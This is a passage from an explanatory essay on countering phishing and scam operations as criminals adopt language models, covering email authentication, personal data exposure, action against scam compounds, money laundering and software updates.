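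Authentication shows that an email came from a particular domain, but not that the domain's owner is honest. Phishers can register their own domain or hijack someone's mailbox, and Hiratsuka notes that some of the emails impersonating brokers passed the checks. Some mail apps now display a company's logo beside messages that pass, which gives readers something easier to check than grammar, at least for companies that have signed up.

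There is only weak evidence that reducing the amount of personal information online makes spear phishing much harder, though the NCSC (2021) recommends it because criminals use such details to make their messages more convincing. At TU Braunschweig, model-written spear phishing worked worst on the people with the most public information, and a single well-chosen offer can work as well as researching each target. A person who deletes half of what is online about them may still leave enough for a convincing email.

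Action against scam compounds does not depend on how scam messages are worded either, although raids may push gangs towards automation. Gressel and colleagues recommend dismantling the networks rather than only arresting low-level recruiters, treating trafficked workers as victims, and disrupting the flow of money. OpenAI also argues that disruption must reach the criminal organisations behind the scams. There is plenty of room for more enforcement. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that police catch fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators and that scam-linked accounts laundered more than $75 billion in cryptocurrency in four years.

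Defenders may do better to target money launderers than the people who write the messages. A gang that replaced most of its writers with models would still need someone to move the money, whether the models mainly improved its English or made conversation cheaper.

If language models mainly give attackers technical skill, defenders need to concentrate more on the software itself. CISA advises people to install updates promptly because flaws can let criminals in, but an update can only help once someone has found and fixed the flaw.
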